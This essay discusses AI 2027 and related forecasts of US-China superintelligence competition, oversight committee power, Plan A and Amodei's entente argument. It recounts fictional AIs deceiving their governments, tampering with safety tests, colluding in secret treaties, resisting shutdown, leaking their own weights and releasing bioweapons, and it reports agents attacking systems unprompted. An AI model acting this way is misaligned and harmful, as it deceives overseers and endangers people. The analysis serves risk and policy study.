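The American government's lead comes from pooled compute and sabotage, and it takes months to become decisive. By February 2028, OpenBrain's AI speeds up its research 200 times and DeepCent's 150 times. These figures compare each company with its own unaided researchers, so they understate the benefit of having more chips. American cyberattacks also slow China's progress by 40%, up from 25% in December.

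### Ten to twenty people and their rules

Once OpenBrain has an AI that follows orders, the company's leaders have to decide whose orders it should follow. OpenBrain's Spec, a set of rules for the AI similar to OpenAI's Model Spec, is vague on this point but seems to give them the highest authority.

In AI 2027, some of the people in charge fantasise about taking over the world, though they wouldn't describe it that way even to themselves. Their arguments sound reasonable but end with one person in command. An executive might think that the president will soon order the AIs to be loyal to him personally, so somebody has to act first. The president might think that nobody voted for the chief executive, so he should restore democratic authority by executive order and work out the details later.

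A small group could also give the AIs a secret loyalty, so that they appeared to serve the company and the government while working for the group. Nobody tries it, because some of the people who could do it have scruples and others fear that their allies or the AIs would betray them. It would also be hard to hide, because anyone who can read Safer-1's reasoning for signs of disobedience could also check it for a secret loyalty.

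The Oversight Committee then writes its power into formal rules. It now has five to ten technology executives, including some from the merged competitors, and five to ten government officials, including the president. The full committee must approve any change to the Spec. The AIs give priority to the committee's formal orders, then to those of individual project leaders, then to those of everyone else in the project. They must not help with unapproved attempts to change the goals of future AIs. All committee members, their staff and their AI assistants can read the logs of every conversation with the models, so nobody can secretly use the AI to plot against the others.

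These rules make the AI loyal to an office, in this case a committee. An early version of the Spec included a general goal of not breaking the law, but *AI 2027* leaves open whether the later AIs would refuse an illegal order that the committee had approved. Congress and the courts have no seats on the committee. Its authority comes from a contract between the Pentagon and a company, so no legislature has voted on it and the public barely knows it exists.

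The balance between executives and officials may also be weaker than it looks. The president can presumably dismiss most of the officials, which would give him control of their votes. If the two groups were the same size, he would need only one executive to win an ordinary vote. The executives have more protection when somebody wants to change the AI's loyalties, because that requires the full committee's approval.

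The protection against secret loyalties gets weaker as the AIs improve. People can read the reasoning of Safer-1 and Safer-2. Safer-3's reasoning is harder to follow, and the company relies partly on Safer-2 to check it. By April 2028 Safer-4 is a superintelligence. The committee members are more confident in their control than ever, but they are also less able than ever to check it, since AIs have written most of the tests that are supposed to show Safer-4 is trustworthy.

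### The 2028 election

In March 2028 the committee realises that Safer-3 could be the best campaign adviser in the world. The vice president is running to succeed the president and is well behind in the polls. Most of the public wants AI development to stop.

Some committee members argue that the sitting government should be free to ask the AI which policies people want, since this would benefit voters too. Others reply that the same argument applies to every candidate. Because the members support different candidates and can all read the logs, nobody can secretly get the AI's help. They agree to give both major parties equal access, some on principle and others because a colleague might tell the press if they tried to rig the election.

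This outcome is much better than one in which the president cuts the opposition off from AI, but it depends on who sits on the committee. By September the president and a number of his allies have seats on it, while few members back the opposing candidate. The election stays mostly fair because enough members vote to keep it that way. If the president had chosen his officials more carefully, or if the members had all backed the same candidate, the same rules would have allowed an unfair election.

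Equal access to the AI also doesn't make the election fair. In May the project releases a smaller version of Safer-4 to the public, with undisclosed instructions to improve people's feelings about AI. AI is the voters' main concern, and the vice president is campaigning on the administration's record of handling it, so the release helps him even if the AI gives both campaigns the same advice. The administration also gets the credit for a peace treaty with China that summer.

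When voters ask who controls the AIs, the vice president mentions a group of national security experts. His opponent wants Congress to control the AI, and the vice president answers that Congress would be too slow. By September he is five points ahead, and he wins easily in November.

### "We win, they lose"

China's leaders start asking for a mutual slowdown in 2027, because they expect to fall permanently behind. They have been preparing to invade Taiwan and consider going to war if they can't get a deal. American and Chinese diplomats discuss a joint research project and an international inspectorate, but neither government trusts the other or wants to look weak, and the talks produce no agreement.

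In February 2028 Safer-3 gives the president three options. He can do nothing and let China overtake the United States, compromise, or race ahead until America can crush China militarily or destroy its government from within. He chooses to race, with the slogan "We win, they lose", which AI 2027 takes from the investor Marc Andreessen. Both countries set up special economic zones where AIs direct the construction of robot factories, and the United States expects to make a million robots a month by the middle of the year.

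Most other countries can only watch. America's closest intelligence allies had received limited access to an older model the previous summer, and the rest of its allies were outraged in October to learn how much it had kept from them. Some European leaders now call for an AI programme of their own, but their countries cannot catch up. Russia threatens unspecified countermeasures. Governments in the Middle East, Africa and South America see that they are becoming irrelevant.

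The Chinese government makes its decisive mistake under this pressure. It suspects that DeepCent's AI has the same faults as Agent-4, but instead of slowing down, it adopts a quick fix that doesn't work. By June its new model, DeepCent-2, is advising the leadership and running the company's security. American diplomats warn the Chinese that the model is probably deceiving them and offer a set of tests. The Chinese run the tests on their own computers, where DeepCent-2 may be able to tamper with them, and the results show no problems.

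In July DeepCent-2 secretly offers Safer-4 a deal. It admits that it doesn't care about China and wants resources for its own research. The two AIs divide outer space according to their strength, so the American side gets most of it. In exchange for a few per cent more of space, DeepCent-2 agrees to let the United States overthrow the Chinese government. The AIs also write a decoy treaty for the public, which appears to give both countries nearly everything they want. DeepCent-2 tells Beijing only about the decoy, but Safer-4 tells the White House everything, so the president knows the treaty is a trick when he signs it.

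To enforce their agreement, the AIs design a third AI, Consensus-1, whose first duty is to uphold the treaty. Both countries gradually replace their chips with new ones that can run only Consensus-1. Neither has to trust the other for this to work. If one country broke the treaty when the replacement was 30% complete, it would have to fight the 30% of its own computers that already ran Consensus-1, as well as all of its rival's. Either country could keep some data centres hidden, but its own Consensus-1 machines would help to find them.

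Around 2030, large pro-democracy protests break out in China. The government tries to suppress them, but its AI systems sabotage the effort. A bloodless coup follows, aided by drones, and then elections are held. Similar things happen elsewhere, and countries join a federal world government that is called the United Nations but is plainly under American control.

The United States has a decisive strategic advantage by this point, but it never has to solve the hardest military problem, which is removing a nuclear state's ability to retaliate. China's missiles hardly matter because the AI its leaders depend on has betrayed them. The outcome is more believable without that military problem, but also more fragile because it depends on the AI's betrayal. If DeepCent had built an AI loyal to Beijing, the president would have had to choose between an honest treaty and a war.

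People in other countries do well materially, and foreign aid and a basic income end poverty even in the developing world. But these people had no say in the vote that started these events, in the treaty, or in the choice of the government that now rules them.

### Who rules afterwards

At home, life is comfortable and closely watched. A superintelligent surveillance system mostly limits itself to real crime, and the AI's skill at public relations calms much dissent. AI 2027 argues that this arrangement can't last. The committee holds the real power although elections continue, and the public will eventually notice and demand that power back. The committee will then have to give it up or use the AI to end democracy.

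An appendix describes how the committee might give up control. If some members plotted to keep power, others could warn Congress or the press. Congress could do little against AIs that all opposed it, but a divided committee couldn't make the AIs serve only one side. More members might then give in to avoid defending the plot in public. Control could pass to Congress and eventually to the voters. A larger group is also more likely to include people who care about outsiders.

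The committee could just as easily keep its power. Some members would have no moral objection, and they could purge colleagues who did or buy them off with a smaller share of power. Others might have broken the law on their way up and fear that a superintelligent investigator would discover it if they lost control. The AI could also make keeping power unusually safe and pleasant. It could persuade the public to want whatever the committee wanted, so there might be no violence and elections might still look real. The committee could then probably hold power indefinitely.

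AI 2027 treats both outcomes as plausible and doesn't choose between them. It suggests that the committee members would have fought this out among themselves in 2028, when Safer-4 could already predict what was coming. By 2030 every member probably knows who won, even if the public doesn't. The AI Futures Project's own summary is more explicit and titles the last part of the slowdown ending "OpenBrain Committee takeover".

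Another appendix explains how one person could seize power, either with an army of robots or through politics. A president could replace officials with loyal AIs, or get excellent strategic advice while denying it to opponents or giving them subtly bad advice. If the Spec told the AIs to obey the chief executive, the chief executive could order them to make the next generation secretly loyal to him or her personally. This would probably be legal, so an AI trained only to obey the law might help.

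AI 2027 suggests several defences. Developers could train AIs not to help anyone secretly change the goals of later models, and to leave any constitutional crisis to the human military. Governments could share the most powerful abilities widely, or allow their use only when many people are watching. The fictional committee adopts versions of some of these measures, and its future is still uncertain.

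### The race ending

If the committee votes the other way, OpenBrain makes a few quick repairs to Agent-4 and continues. Agent-4 designs a successor, Agent-5, to protect Agent-4's interests. Agent-5 is so helpful that the committee keeps giving it more freedom. China's leader, who now fears AI, offers large concessions in return for a pause. OpenBrain's executives argue that the president shouldn't stop while he is winning, and he agrees.

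The American and Chinese AIs again make a treaty and merge into a system called Consensus-1, but this time neither serves a government. In mid-2030, Consensus-1 releases biological weapons that kill nearly everyone.

The most disturbing thing about this ending is how much it looks like the other one. In both, the public sees a peace treaty, cures for diseases and a generous basic income, while officials rely on an AI that gives excellent advice. Even the committee can't be sure which ending it is in, because its safety researchers know that if Safer-4 has hidden goals, they won't find out until it is too late. A government could believe for years that it commanded a superintelligence before it learned otherwise.

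### What critics and events have changed

Most public criticism has been about the dates. After several newspapers reported that Kokotajlo had postponed the end of humanity, the AI Futures Project replied in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* that it had never been confident about 2027. It had considered 2027 the single most likely year, but had put most of the probability on later years. When the scenario came out, Kokotajlo saw an even chance of AGI by 2028, and Lifland by 2031. By January 2026 they had moved these dates to the end of 2030 and the start of 2035. Part of Lifland's change followed corrections to the model behind the forecast.

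The forecasts have since moved back toward earlier dates. In April 2026, Kokotajlo brought forward his estimate for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). The group's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) calculated that AI was progressing at 70 to 90% of the speed in the story, and judged the chapter on coding in early 2026 very accurate.

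The scenario's political predictions have been less accurate. In the story, China's leader begins to nationalise AI research in mid-2026 and sends most new chips to one enormous site. The update found no sign that this had happened. This matters because fear of a centralised Chinese project drives nearly every decision Washington makes in the story, including the compute deal. A president who faced several competing Chinese companies would find it harder to persuade American executives to give up their own companies. In reality, Washington did gain power over AI companies in 2026 through contracts and control of releases, but it did not get a seat in their management.

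No American company has pulled as far ahead of its rivals as OpenBrain does in AI 2027. The AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) reworks the story with three American companies only a month apart. The president again uses the Defense Production Act and creates an Oversight Committee, but he also takes most of OpenBrain's compute and sells it to a competitor with a more trustworthy AI.

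In this version Agent-4 also resists being shut down. It lets Chinese hackers steal a copy of it and later leaks its weights across the internet. It then contacts the leaders of several dozen countries, tells them that the United States plans to make them permanent client states, and offers to help them catch up. The president can lose control of the technology even if he controls every large data centre in the country, partly because governments that expect him to use it to dominate them have a reason to listen to Agent-4.

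The most serious objection to the slowdown ending comes from Kokotajlo himself. In that ending, OpenBrain discovers in October 2027 that Agent-4 is dangerous and has an aligned replacement by January. In his July 2026 interview with Rodriguez and Cox, he said that a few months would probably not be enough, and that under current conditions AIs would more likely than not turn on people. He wasn't sure that even ten years would be enough. If he is right, an American government that won this race would probably not have an AI that obeyed it.

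### Plan A

In July 2026 Kokotajlo's group, the AI Futures Project, published *AI 2040*, which makes the recommendation that *AI 2027* had left out. Its "Plan A" is another year-by-year story, in which the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence from 2030 until 2040. Axios reports in *New warning calls for slowing race to superintelligence* that the plan would spread power across more companies and countries.

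Scott Alexander, who helped write it, explains the agreement in *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The two governments first take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, which only a few factories can make. They then use customer records and the enormous power consumption of data centres to find about 98.5% of the existing chips. Finally, they move these chips to licensed data centres that inspectors from both countries can monitor, so that each government can check that the other isn't secretly building something dangerous.

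Existing companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Alibaba and DeepSeek keep training and selling models, under a limit on AI ability that the United States and China raise at the same time. The companies publish their research so that others can catch up and check what values they are giving their AIs. In the mid-2030s everyone pauses when AI is about as good as the best human experts, and uses it to work on alignment. Each country regulates its own companies, so there is no single world regulator.

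Plan A almost reverses the politics of the slowdown ending, where the president solves his problems by putting half the world's compute under one committee. Kokotajlo now considers it terrible for a few chief executives, "or maybe one president", to control armies of AI geniuses. He points out that nuclear weapons would do little to help a president become a dictator at home, whereas superintelligence would be very effective in domestic politics. He thinks this gives Americans a reason to want a deal even if they expect to win the race.

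Other countries get less from the plan. They can join and receive access to AI, data centres on their territory and a share of the wealth, but Alexander describes them as observers who don't really get a vote. He adds that their participation isn't strictly necessary, because no other country can do much with AI. They would be safer than in *AI 2027* but nearly as dependent on the two leading powers.

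Alexander also explains why the pause can't last much longer. Arms control agreements tend to collapse within a few decades, and a country that hid 1.5% of its chips might reach an intelligence explosion in a little over ten years. Better hardware would eventually let people train dangerous AI on equipment too small for inspectors to find. Critics doubt that the plan would be safe for even ten years. In a comment on AI Futures Project's announcement, one reader objected that if companies publish their research, somebody may discover a method that needs so little compute that controlling data centres would be useless. The reply was that secrecy would make it harder for the public to judge the risks.

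Another danger is that the world would keep building data centres during the pause. If the agreement then broke down, Kokotajlo expects the race would resume with ten or even a hundred times as much compute. thezvi, in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, reports that the researcher Tom Davidson shares this worry about "dry tinder". Under the plan, each side should be able to destroy the other's new data centres if the deal fails, but this deterrent would have to survive a crisis.

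Kokotajlo and his colleagues put the chance that governments adopt something like Plan A at 5 to 20%. Even if they did, Kokotajlo thinks there would be about a 15% chance of total catastrophe. He now wants the United States to regulate its own companies first and then invite China to do the same, since Chinese companies depend heavily on American advances and would slow down too.

A critical response, also titled *AI 2040*, welcomes the openness but objects that the deal has no real procedure for making decisions. The plan describes in detail how the two governments would watch each other's computers and threaten to destroy them. It gives much less guidance for a case where Washington thinks it is safe to raise the limit on AI and Beijing doesn't. The fictional Oversight Committee could at least settle such a question with a 6–4 vote.

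## If China's government commanded superintelligence

In both endings of *AI 2027*, China's AI betrays China's leaders. If it obeyed them, it would answer to the Chinese Communist Party, which controls the government, the courts and the armed forces. Voters couldn't remove the Party, and a company that objected to its orders, as Anthropic objected to the Pentagon's, would have little chance of winning in court.

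### How Beijing directs its AI companies

China has no comprehensive national law on AI, but on 3 November 2026 its economic planning agency said it would speed up work on one, according to Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026). Officials want the law to cover data, computing power, algorithms and key applications, with safety standards that apply from development to deployment. AiSeek's *China prepares AI safety rules spanning development to deployment* (2026) found no timetable in the reports.

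For now, ministries rely on standards and plans. The industry ministry had written nearly 200 key AI standards by August, and several cities were organising ethics reviews, according to *China has formulated nearly 200 key standards for AI sector* (2026). Beijing has also released a safety framework, in which officials warn that AI may begin to accelerate its own progress.

The state is also an investor and a customer. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, mentions a national fund for the chip industry that began years before the United States restricted chip exports. It reports that the Chinese army buys commercial AI, including DeepSeek models that coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles.

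Only some of this is ownership. A state fund that buys shares in a chip maker owns part of it, and officials may then influence which laboratories get its chips. But standards, plans and army contracts don't make the state the owner of a laboratory. Anthropic describes Chinese laboratories as under the Party's "jurisdiction and control", which is fair if it means the Party could give them orders they would find very hard to refuse. It doesn't mean officials choose what the laboratories train each week. *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (Thorbecke, 2026) cites a Bloomberg Intelligence count of nearly 1,000 large language models in China. That looks more like a crowded market than a single state project.

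Washington also influenced AI companies in 2026 without owning them, but it met resistance in court, in Congress and among the companies' staff. Beijing would face much less resistance if it decided to command its AI companies rather than influence them. The planned law could make this easier, because a government that regulates algorithms could require developers to train their models to put the Party's instructions first, though nobody has reported that the law contains such a clause.

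### Is Beijing trying to build superintelligence first?

China's official plans are mostly about using AI. Brookings describes the 2017 national plan and the newer "AI Plus" initiative as efforts to bring AI into manufacturing, health care, research, education and government services. In July 2026 China's leader, Xi Jinping, compared AI to a swift horse that should run fast and steadily, and said AI had to be safe, reliable and controllable. Xinhua's *从千里马之喻看人工智能发展与治理的辩证之道* (2026), a commentary on the speech, adds that without reins the horse might run wild.

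Some company leaders are more ambitious. Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist has called recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, "a very plain idea". The blogger jacquesthibs (2026) collected these remarks in *Trump on superintelligence* and has the impression that Chinese companies now take AGI seriously, but not yet superintelligence. Superintelligence is familiar in the official press, however. In January the *People's Daily*, the Party's newspaper, published *为何全球关注超级人工智能* (Peng and Zeng, 2026), a conversation about why the whole world was paying attention to it.

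In November an essay in the Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, went further. Qing Yuan (2026), in *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战*, wrote that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints, and that during an intelligence explosion AI might develop goals people did not expect and even threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. But jacquesthibs points out that some readers may take the essay as the journal's own view and not a change of policy, and it doesn't call for slower development. The Chinese phrase for "intelligence explosion" can also have a looser meaning, like "a burst of intelligence".

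The essay does show that people close to the leadership have considered the possibility of losing control of AI. Two months earlier, the Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reported that Chinese policymakers had been preparing for some of the dangers that worried Anthropic's researchers. A party that tolerates no rival has reason to fear an AI that doesn't obey it. That fear could lead Beijing to move slowly or to take direct control of the most capable systems.

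Other analysts see a more immediate threat. *Red Lines* (2026), from the Washington national security think tank CNAS, calls China's advanced AI a serious and growing danger to the United States. Anthropic argues that the Party is highly motivated to make China the leading AI power and that its military strategists hope AI will help them surpass the American armed forces. In April the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, listed the technology contest between great powers among six kinds of threat to China, according to Trivium China (2026). He was struck by how AI had helped identify targets and support decisions in the war between the United States, Israel and Iran.

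This is good evidence that Beijing wants powerful AI, including for war, but not that it is racing to build superintelligence. A government in such a race would probably pool its chips and keep its best models secret. But Moonshot, DeepSeek and Zhipu have recently published the weights of leading models, so anyone can download them, including Americans. A secret project could exist outside these companies, but it would need a great many chips, and China is short of them. Beijing could also change its mind quickly if it became convinced that the United States was about to gain a decisive advantage.

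American policy has often assumed that Beijing is already pursuing superintelligence. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* traces this assumption to 2021 and 2022, when general concern about the misuse of advanced AI became concern that China would reach AGI first and gain "unspecified advantages". Washington's broad export controls on chips followed in October 2022.

### The gap in models and in compute

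Anthropic estimated in May 2026 that the best American models were at least several months ahead of the best Chinese ones, and Brookings gives a similar estimate. Chinese companies have since released much stronger models. Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July, came fourth among 189 models in a ranking by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. Zhipu's GLM-5.3 beat both GPT-5.6 and Mythos 5 on one test of reasoning about software vulnerabilities. Zhou (2026) cites these results in *从技术变革到全球治理，人工智能的发展态势与秩序构建* as evidence that the gap keeps narrowing. However, three models still ranked above Kimi K3, and one test doesn't show that GLM-5.3 is better at hacking in general.

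The gap in compute is much larger and seems to be growing. According to an analysis that Anthropic cites, Huawei will produce 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. These figures compare only two chip makers. Chinese companies also use some American chips, and Google and Amazon make their own. A study of the two countries as a whole estimates that the United States would have about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector if it tightened its export controls.

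Anthropic thinks Chinese laboratories have stayed close to the leaders because they have talented researchers, exploit loopholes in the export controls and use distillation, training a model on the answers of a better one. As a competitor, Anthropic has a commercial interest in this explanation and in stricter controls. But if the explanation is right, Chinese companies will find it easier to follow the leaders than to overtake them, because a company in the lead has no better model to copy.

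A lead in compute would also matter more once AI did most of the research, as in *AI 2027*. Anthropic believes the United States could establish a lead of 12 to 24 months if it closed the loopholes and stopped distillation. To build superintelligence first, China would probably need a much more efficient method, stolen American work, easier access to American chips or a long American slowdown. None of these is impossible, and *Qiushi* could be wrong about what its own government will do next year.

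### Amodei's argument

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has made the best-known case that democracies must reach superintelligence first. In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, he predicted that AI would greatly improve health and reduce poverty, but saw no strong reason to think it would favour democracy or peace. He argued that better propaganda and surveillance would help autocrats in particular.

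Amodei therefore proposed an "entente", a coalition of democracies that would secure the supply of chips, delay its adversaries' access to them and build a clear lead in AI. The coalition would use AI to gain military superiority and share the benefits with countries that supported it. As more countries joined, its adversaries would eventually find it better to stop competing and accept the same deal. This resembles Aschenbrenner's offer to other countries, and Amodei also compares it to Atoms for Peace. He hoped the result might be an "eternal 1991", a lasting version of the moment when the Soviet Union collapsed and liberal democracy seemed to have won.

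In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei imagined AI as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", with perhaps 50 million members, all more capable than any Nobel Prize winner. He feared that a dictatorship that owned such a country could repress people with fewer human enforcers. AI could read everyone's messages, detect disloyalty before people organised, and shape each person's opinions over many years. Citizens without powerful AI of their own would have almost no means of overthrowing the government, so its repression could become permanent.

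Other countries might not be safe either. Amodei doubts that nuclear weapons would reliably deter such a state, since AI might find submarines or interfere with the satellites that detect launches. A government could also use propaganda and surveillance to take over another country so gradually that its victims never had a clear reason to fire a missile. Defences would require AI of similar quality, which other countries might be unable to build in time if the leader had an intelligence explosion first. Even with a balance of power between countries, several dictatorships could each control their own people indefinitely.

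Amodei ranks the Chinese Communist Party as the greatest danger because it combines advanced AI, autocracy and an existing surveillance state. Anthropic points to Xinjiang, where security agencies already use facial recognition, biometric data and monitored communications against ethnic minorities. Amodei therefore wants the United States not to sell China chips, chip-making tools or data centres.

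He ranks democracies with advanced AI second. He says they should use AI for defence in every way except those that would make them more like their adversaries, and he rules out mass surveillance and mass propaganda against their own citizens.

By the autumn, rapid progress and an incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems without instructions had convinced Amodei that AI was moving too fast. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) asked companies and governments to slow down and to seek an agreement with authoritarian states as far as they could verify it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) still wrote that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first" and wanted to keep the export controls. He thus wants China to cooperate on safety while the United States restricts China's access to chips.

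### Replies to Amodei

Critics object that this argument speeds up the race that makes AI dangerous. Current Affairs' *AI and Nationalism Are a Deadly Combination* accuses Amodei of ignoring the security dilemma, in which one country's defensive measures look aggressive to another, which then arms itself. The physicist Max Tegmark, in *The AGI Entente Delusion*, calls the strategy "fundamentally flawed and against US national security interests".

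Amodei's words give Beijing reason for alarm. He wants democracies to use their intelligence services to "disrupt and degrade autocracies from the inside", and suggests that autocracy may be unacceptable in an age of powerful AI. If Party leaders take this seriously, they will see an American lead as a threat to their rule, and will have less reason to accept second place in exchange for medicine and economic growth.

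Not all his critics want the United States to stop developing AI. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that it can't give up AI while China continues, but asks what a lead would consist of, how large it would have to be, and how a slightly better model would lead to military domination. Factories, energy and alliances matter too. If AI became powerful enough to make them irrelevant, the United States might not be able to control it. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, supports the export controls but thinks the adversarial framing makes a good outcome less likely. Krasodomski (2026), in *Is AI really getting out of control?*, takes Anthropic's safety warnings seriously but doesn't want them used as an excuse for more rivalry with Beijing.

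The strength of the security dilemma depends partly on whether China would slow down if the United States did, and there is a little evidence that it might. On 20 November, the day after he met Xi in Shenzhen, Trump said they had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI, and Treasury Secretary Bessent said both wanted humans to stay involved in military decisions. China's short account of the meeting adds few details, according to jacquesthibs. Neither government has agreed to limit its most capable models.

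Current Affairs also argues that Amodei confuses autocracy with aggression. It says that a government's treatment of its own citizens doesn't predict whether it will attack its neighbours, and that the United States has been far more aggressive than China, from Vietnam to its recent seizure of Venezuela's president. This is a fair objection to treating "democratic" as a synonym for "safe for foreigners". But the comparison leaves out Taiwan, and past behaviour is an imperfect guide. China has never had the military reach of the United States, and might behave very differently if it did.

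The entente would also have to trust American institutions to control superintelligence. Amodei acknowledges that some democratic safeguards are eroding, and that AI could help a government get around them because so few people would need to cooperate. He wants new laws, and perhaps a constitutional amendment. Yet his strategy would give the government more powerful AI whether or not Congress passed those laws. The Decoder pointed out in January that Anthropic's products could strengthen autocracy at home, and that Claude was already available on classified networks through Palantir, whose software American immigration authorities use to track people down. The Pentagon gave Anthropic its ultimatum a month later.

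Chinese writers describe American leadership as the problem. Without naming the United States, Qing Yuan accuses "individual countries" of using security as a pretext for repeated export controls and of forming small clubs outside the United Nations. The essay cites World Bank figures showing that a few rich countries have 87% of large AI models and 91% of AI venture investment. Zhou argues that Washington has replaced its hands-off approach with tighter state control because it sees AI as a tool of national security. He notes that Washington blacklisted Anthropic even as news reports described the American military using AI to select targets in Iran, and he takes this as a sign of deep conflict within the government over who controls AI.

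Their alternative is an order based on the United Nations and a new World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai. Qiushi's *携手构建公正合理的全球人工智能治理体系* (2026) rejects putting one country's security above that of others and insists that every sovereign state may choose its own way to govern AI. Smaller countries might welcome this principle. It would also protect the Party from outside criticism of how it uses AI on Chinese citizens, the people Amodei expects to suffer most.

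### Citizens, neighbours and Taiwan

For citizens, the type of regime would matter most. If an American president ordered a superintelligence to watch everyone, the order would have to survive lawsuits, leaks, congressional hearings and the next election. The Chinese Communist Party has already built a surveillance state without facing any of these, so a superintelligence would mainly make surveillance cheaper and more thorough. Chinese citizens also couldn't vote the Party out if it went too far.

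This difference would last only as long as the American institutions did. Amodei thinks the US government could probably record every public conversation without violating the constitution, and AI could then work out the loyalties of most citizens. If a president used such a system to escape the courts and the voters, Americans might soon be no freer than people in China.

Neighbouring countries would have no vote in Beijing or Washington. Testimony to the House Homeland Security Committee (2025) describes a possible Chinese-led order in which Beijing would lead the main international institutions, split Western alliances, spread autocratic norms and keep military bases around the world. Much of this comes from relative power. The United States also has bases around the world and great influence over international institutions, and any country far ahead in AI would probably want both. The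 spread of autocratic norms depends more on the regime. Anthropic argues that China's exports of surveillance technology already help other autocrats stifle dissent, and a Chinese superintelligence could help them much more.

Poorer neighbours might still prefer China's terms at first. Xi has promised developing countries 5,000 training places over five years and AI centres for several groups of states, including the Association of Southeast Asian Nations. Chinese companies also charge much less for their models, and a country that has downloaded a model's weights can't lose access overnight the way Anthropic's foreign customers lost Fable 5 in June. But a government that commanded superintelligence would have little reason to let anyone download its system, so its neighbours would depend on Beijing's goodwill, as others had depended on Washington's.

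Taiwan's situation is different because Beijing claims the island as its own territory. Chen lists Taiwan among the separatist threats, alongside Tibet and Xinjiang, so Chinese officials would regard taking control of it as a domestic matter. A superintelligence could let them take it without a landing, for example by disabling its defences or persuading its people that resistance was hopeless. Amodei wants democracies to use AI to help Taiwan resist cyberattacks, and thinks autonomous drones would probably be essential to its defence.

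Taiwan would probably be safer if the American government commanded superintelligence instead, although the island would depend even more on decisions in Washington. The danger from Beijing depends partly on relative power, since China already wants to take the island but may not be able to do so without unacceptable losses. It also comes from a territorial claim that a more democratic Chinese government might not give up. China's type of government would matter most after a takeover, when some 23 million people who now choose their own government would come under the Communist Party's surveillance.

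## Economic growth as a route to dominance over other countries

A country with superintelligence might gain a decisive strategic advantage over the others without attacking anyone. Its economy could grow so much faster than theirs that it eventually produced nearly everything in the world. Tom Davidson explores this possibility in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025). He calls the essay speculative and deliberately leaves out military responses.

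### How a one-year lead could keep growing

In recent history, countries have doubled their output roughly every 30 years. A richer country can build more machines, but it can't manufacture more people to run them. With AGI and capable robots, it could spend its output on more labour, which would produce more output to spend on still more labour. Davidson therefore expects the growth rate to rise as the economy expands, though he acknowledges that most economists don't expect AGI to speed up growth much.

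Under steady growth, a lead stays the same size. If two countries both grow by 10% a year and one is a year behind, the leader is always 10% richer. But suppose that the growth rate rises in proportion to output, Y:

dY/dt = 0.1 × Y²

A country that starts with an output of 1 grows at 10% a year at first, and at 100% a year once its output reaches 10. After t years its output is 10 / (10 − t). A second country following the same path one year behind has an output of 10 / (11 − t).

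| Years since the leader started | Leader's output | Follower's output | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | 1 | 1.1 |
| 5 | 2 | 1.7 | 1.2 |
| 9 | 10 | 5 | 2 |
| 9.9 | 100 | 9.1 | 11 |

This is an illustration, not a forecast, because the formula gives an infinite output in year 10. Long before then, a real economy would run short of land, energy or materials, or couldn't build factories fast enough. Davidson estimates that soon after AGI, the world's stock of factories and machines would take about a year to double, although he thinks doubling in weeks might be possible at the limits of technology.

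The follower in this example would reach the same point exactly a year later. If growth eventually stopped at some physical limit, the follower would catch up. The leader would be enormously superior for a year, and its lasting position would depend on what it did in that time.

### How large the leader would have to be

Davidson uses the same kind of equation but gives countries different starting sizes, so the biggest one grows fastest. But countries trade, so a whole trading bloc's size matters more than any one member's. The United States produces about a quarter of world output. If every country got AGI at once, the other countries could trade among themselves and outgrow it. To outgrow everyone else, a country or bloc would need more than half of world output.

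Davidson thinks the United States could use its lead in AI to grow its economy enough to dominate other countries. Britain's share of world output grew eightfold during the industrial revolution, and he calculates that a similar rise would give the United States about 70%. If American output rose eightfold relative to the rest of the world's, from a ratio of 1:3 to 8:3, its share would be 73%. The share itself couldn't rise eightfold, because it is already about a quarter.

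China could also pass 50% of world output if it led in AI, especially if superintelligence required a huge industrial expansion. It already has a strong industrial base. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) reports that China accounted for 54% of the industrial robots installed worldwide in 2024. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half of world output, so they could try to outgrow everyone else as a bloc.

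### Copying, and whether the leader would sell

Davidson finds the objection that followers can copy leaders most convincing. Japan and China grew much faster than the United States for parts of the twentieth century because they could adopt technology others had already developed. In AI, OpenAI made systems like its o1 reasoning model much easier to build just by announcing the model with a graph of how extra computing time improved its answers.

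The leading country's own companies would also want to sell their AI abroad. Davidson imagines American AI teaching German workers to build better robots in their existing factories. Most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States, so most of the new robots would be built there, and those robots would then build the next generation there. To prevent this, the US government would have to forbid sales that made Americans richer, and American companies might lose the customers to Chinese ones.

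Competing companies would therefore probably sell access, while a government that controlled them might not. Davidson concludes that the United States or China probably could outgrow the world, but only with a large, well-coordinated effort to stop technology from spreading. He thinks the most likely version is an American-led bloc that extends today's chip export controls in order to outgrow authoritarian countries. Another possibility is that a small group seizes power in a coup and uses obedient AI to run the government and the economy.

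One reader of the LessWrong version of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* argued in a comment that leaks and spying would fall sharply once AI did all the research, because no human would know the secrets. The reader thought that even a small nation with a long enough head start could then outgrow everyone, unless others attacked it or imposed a very strong embargo. But foreign buyers could still take exported robots apart to see how they work. The evidence so far suggests that other countries can keep up by copying. *The Great AI Game*, from the Austrian foreign policy institute oiip, credits open models with keeping advanced AI within reach of second-tier states "for now".

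### Chips, materials and space

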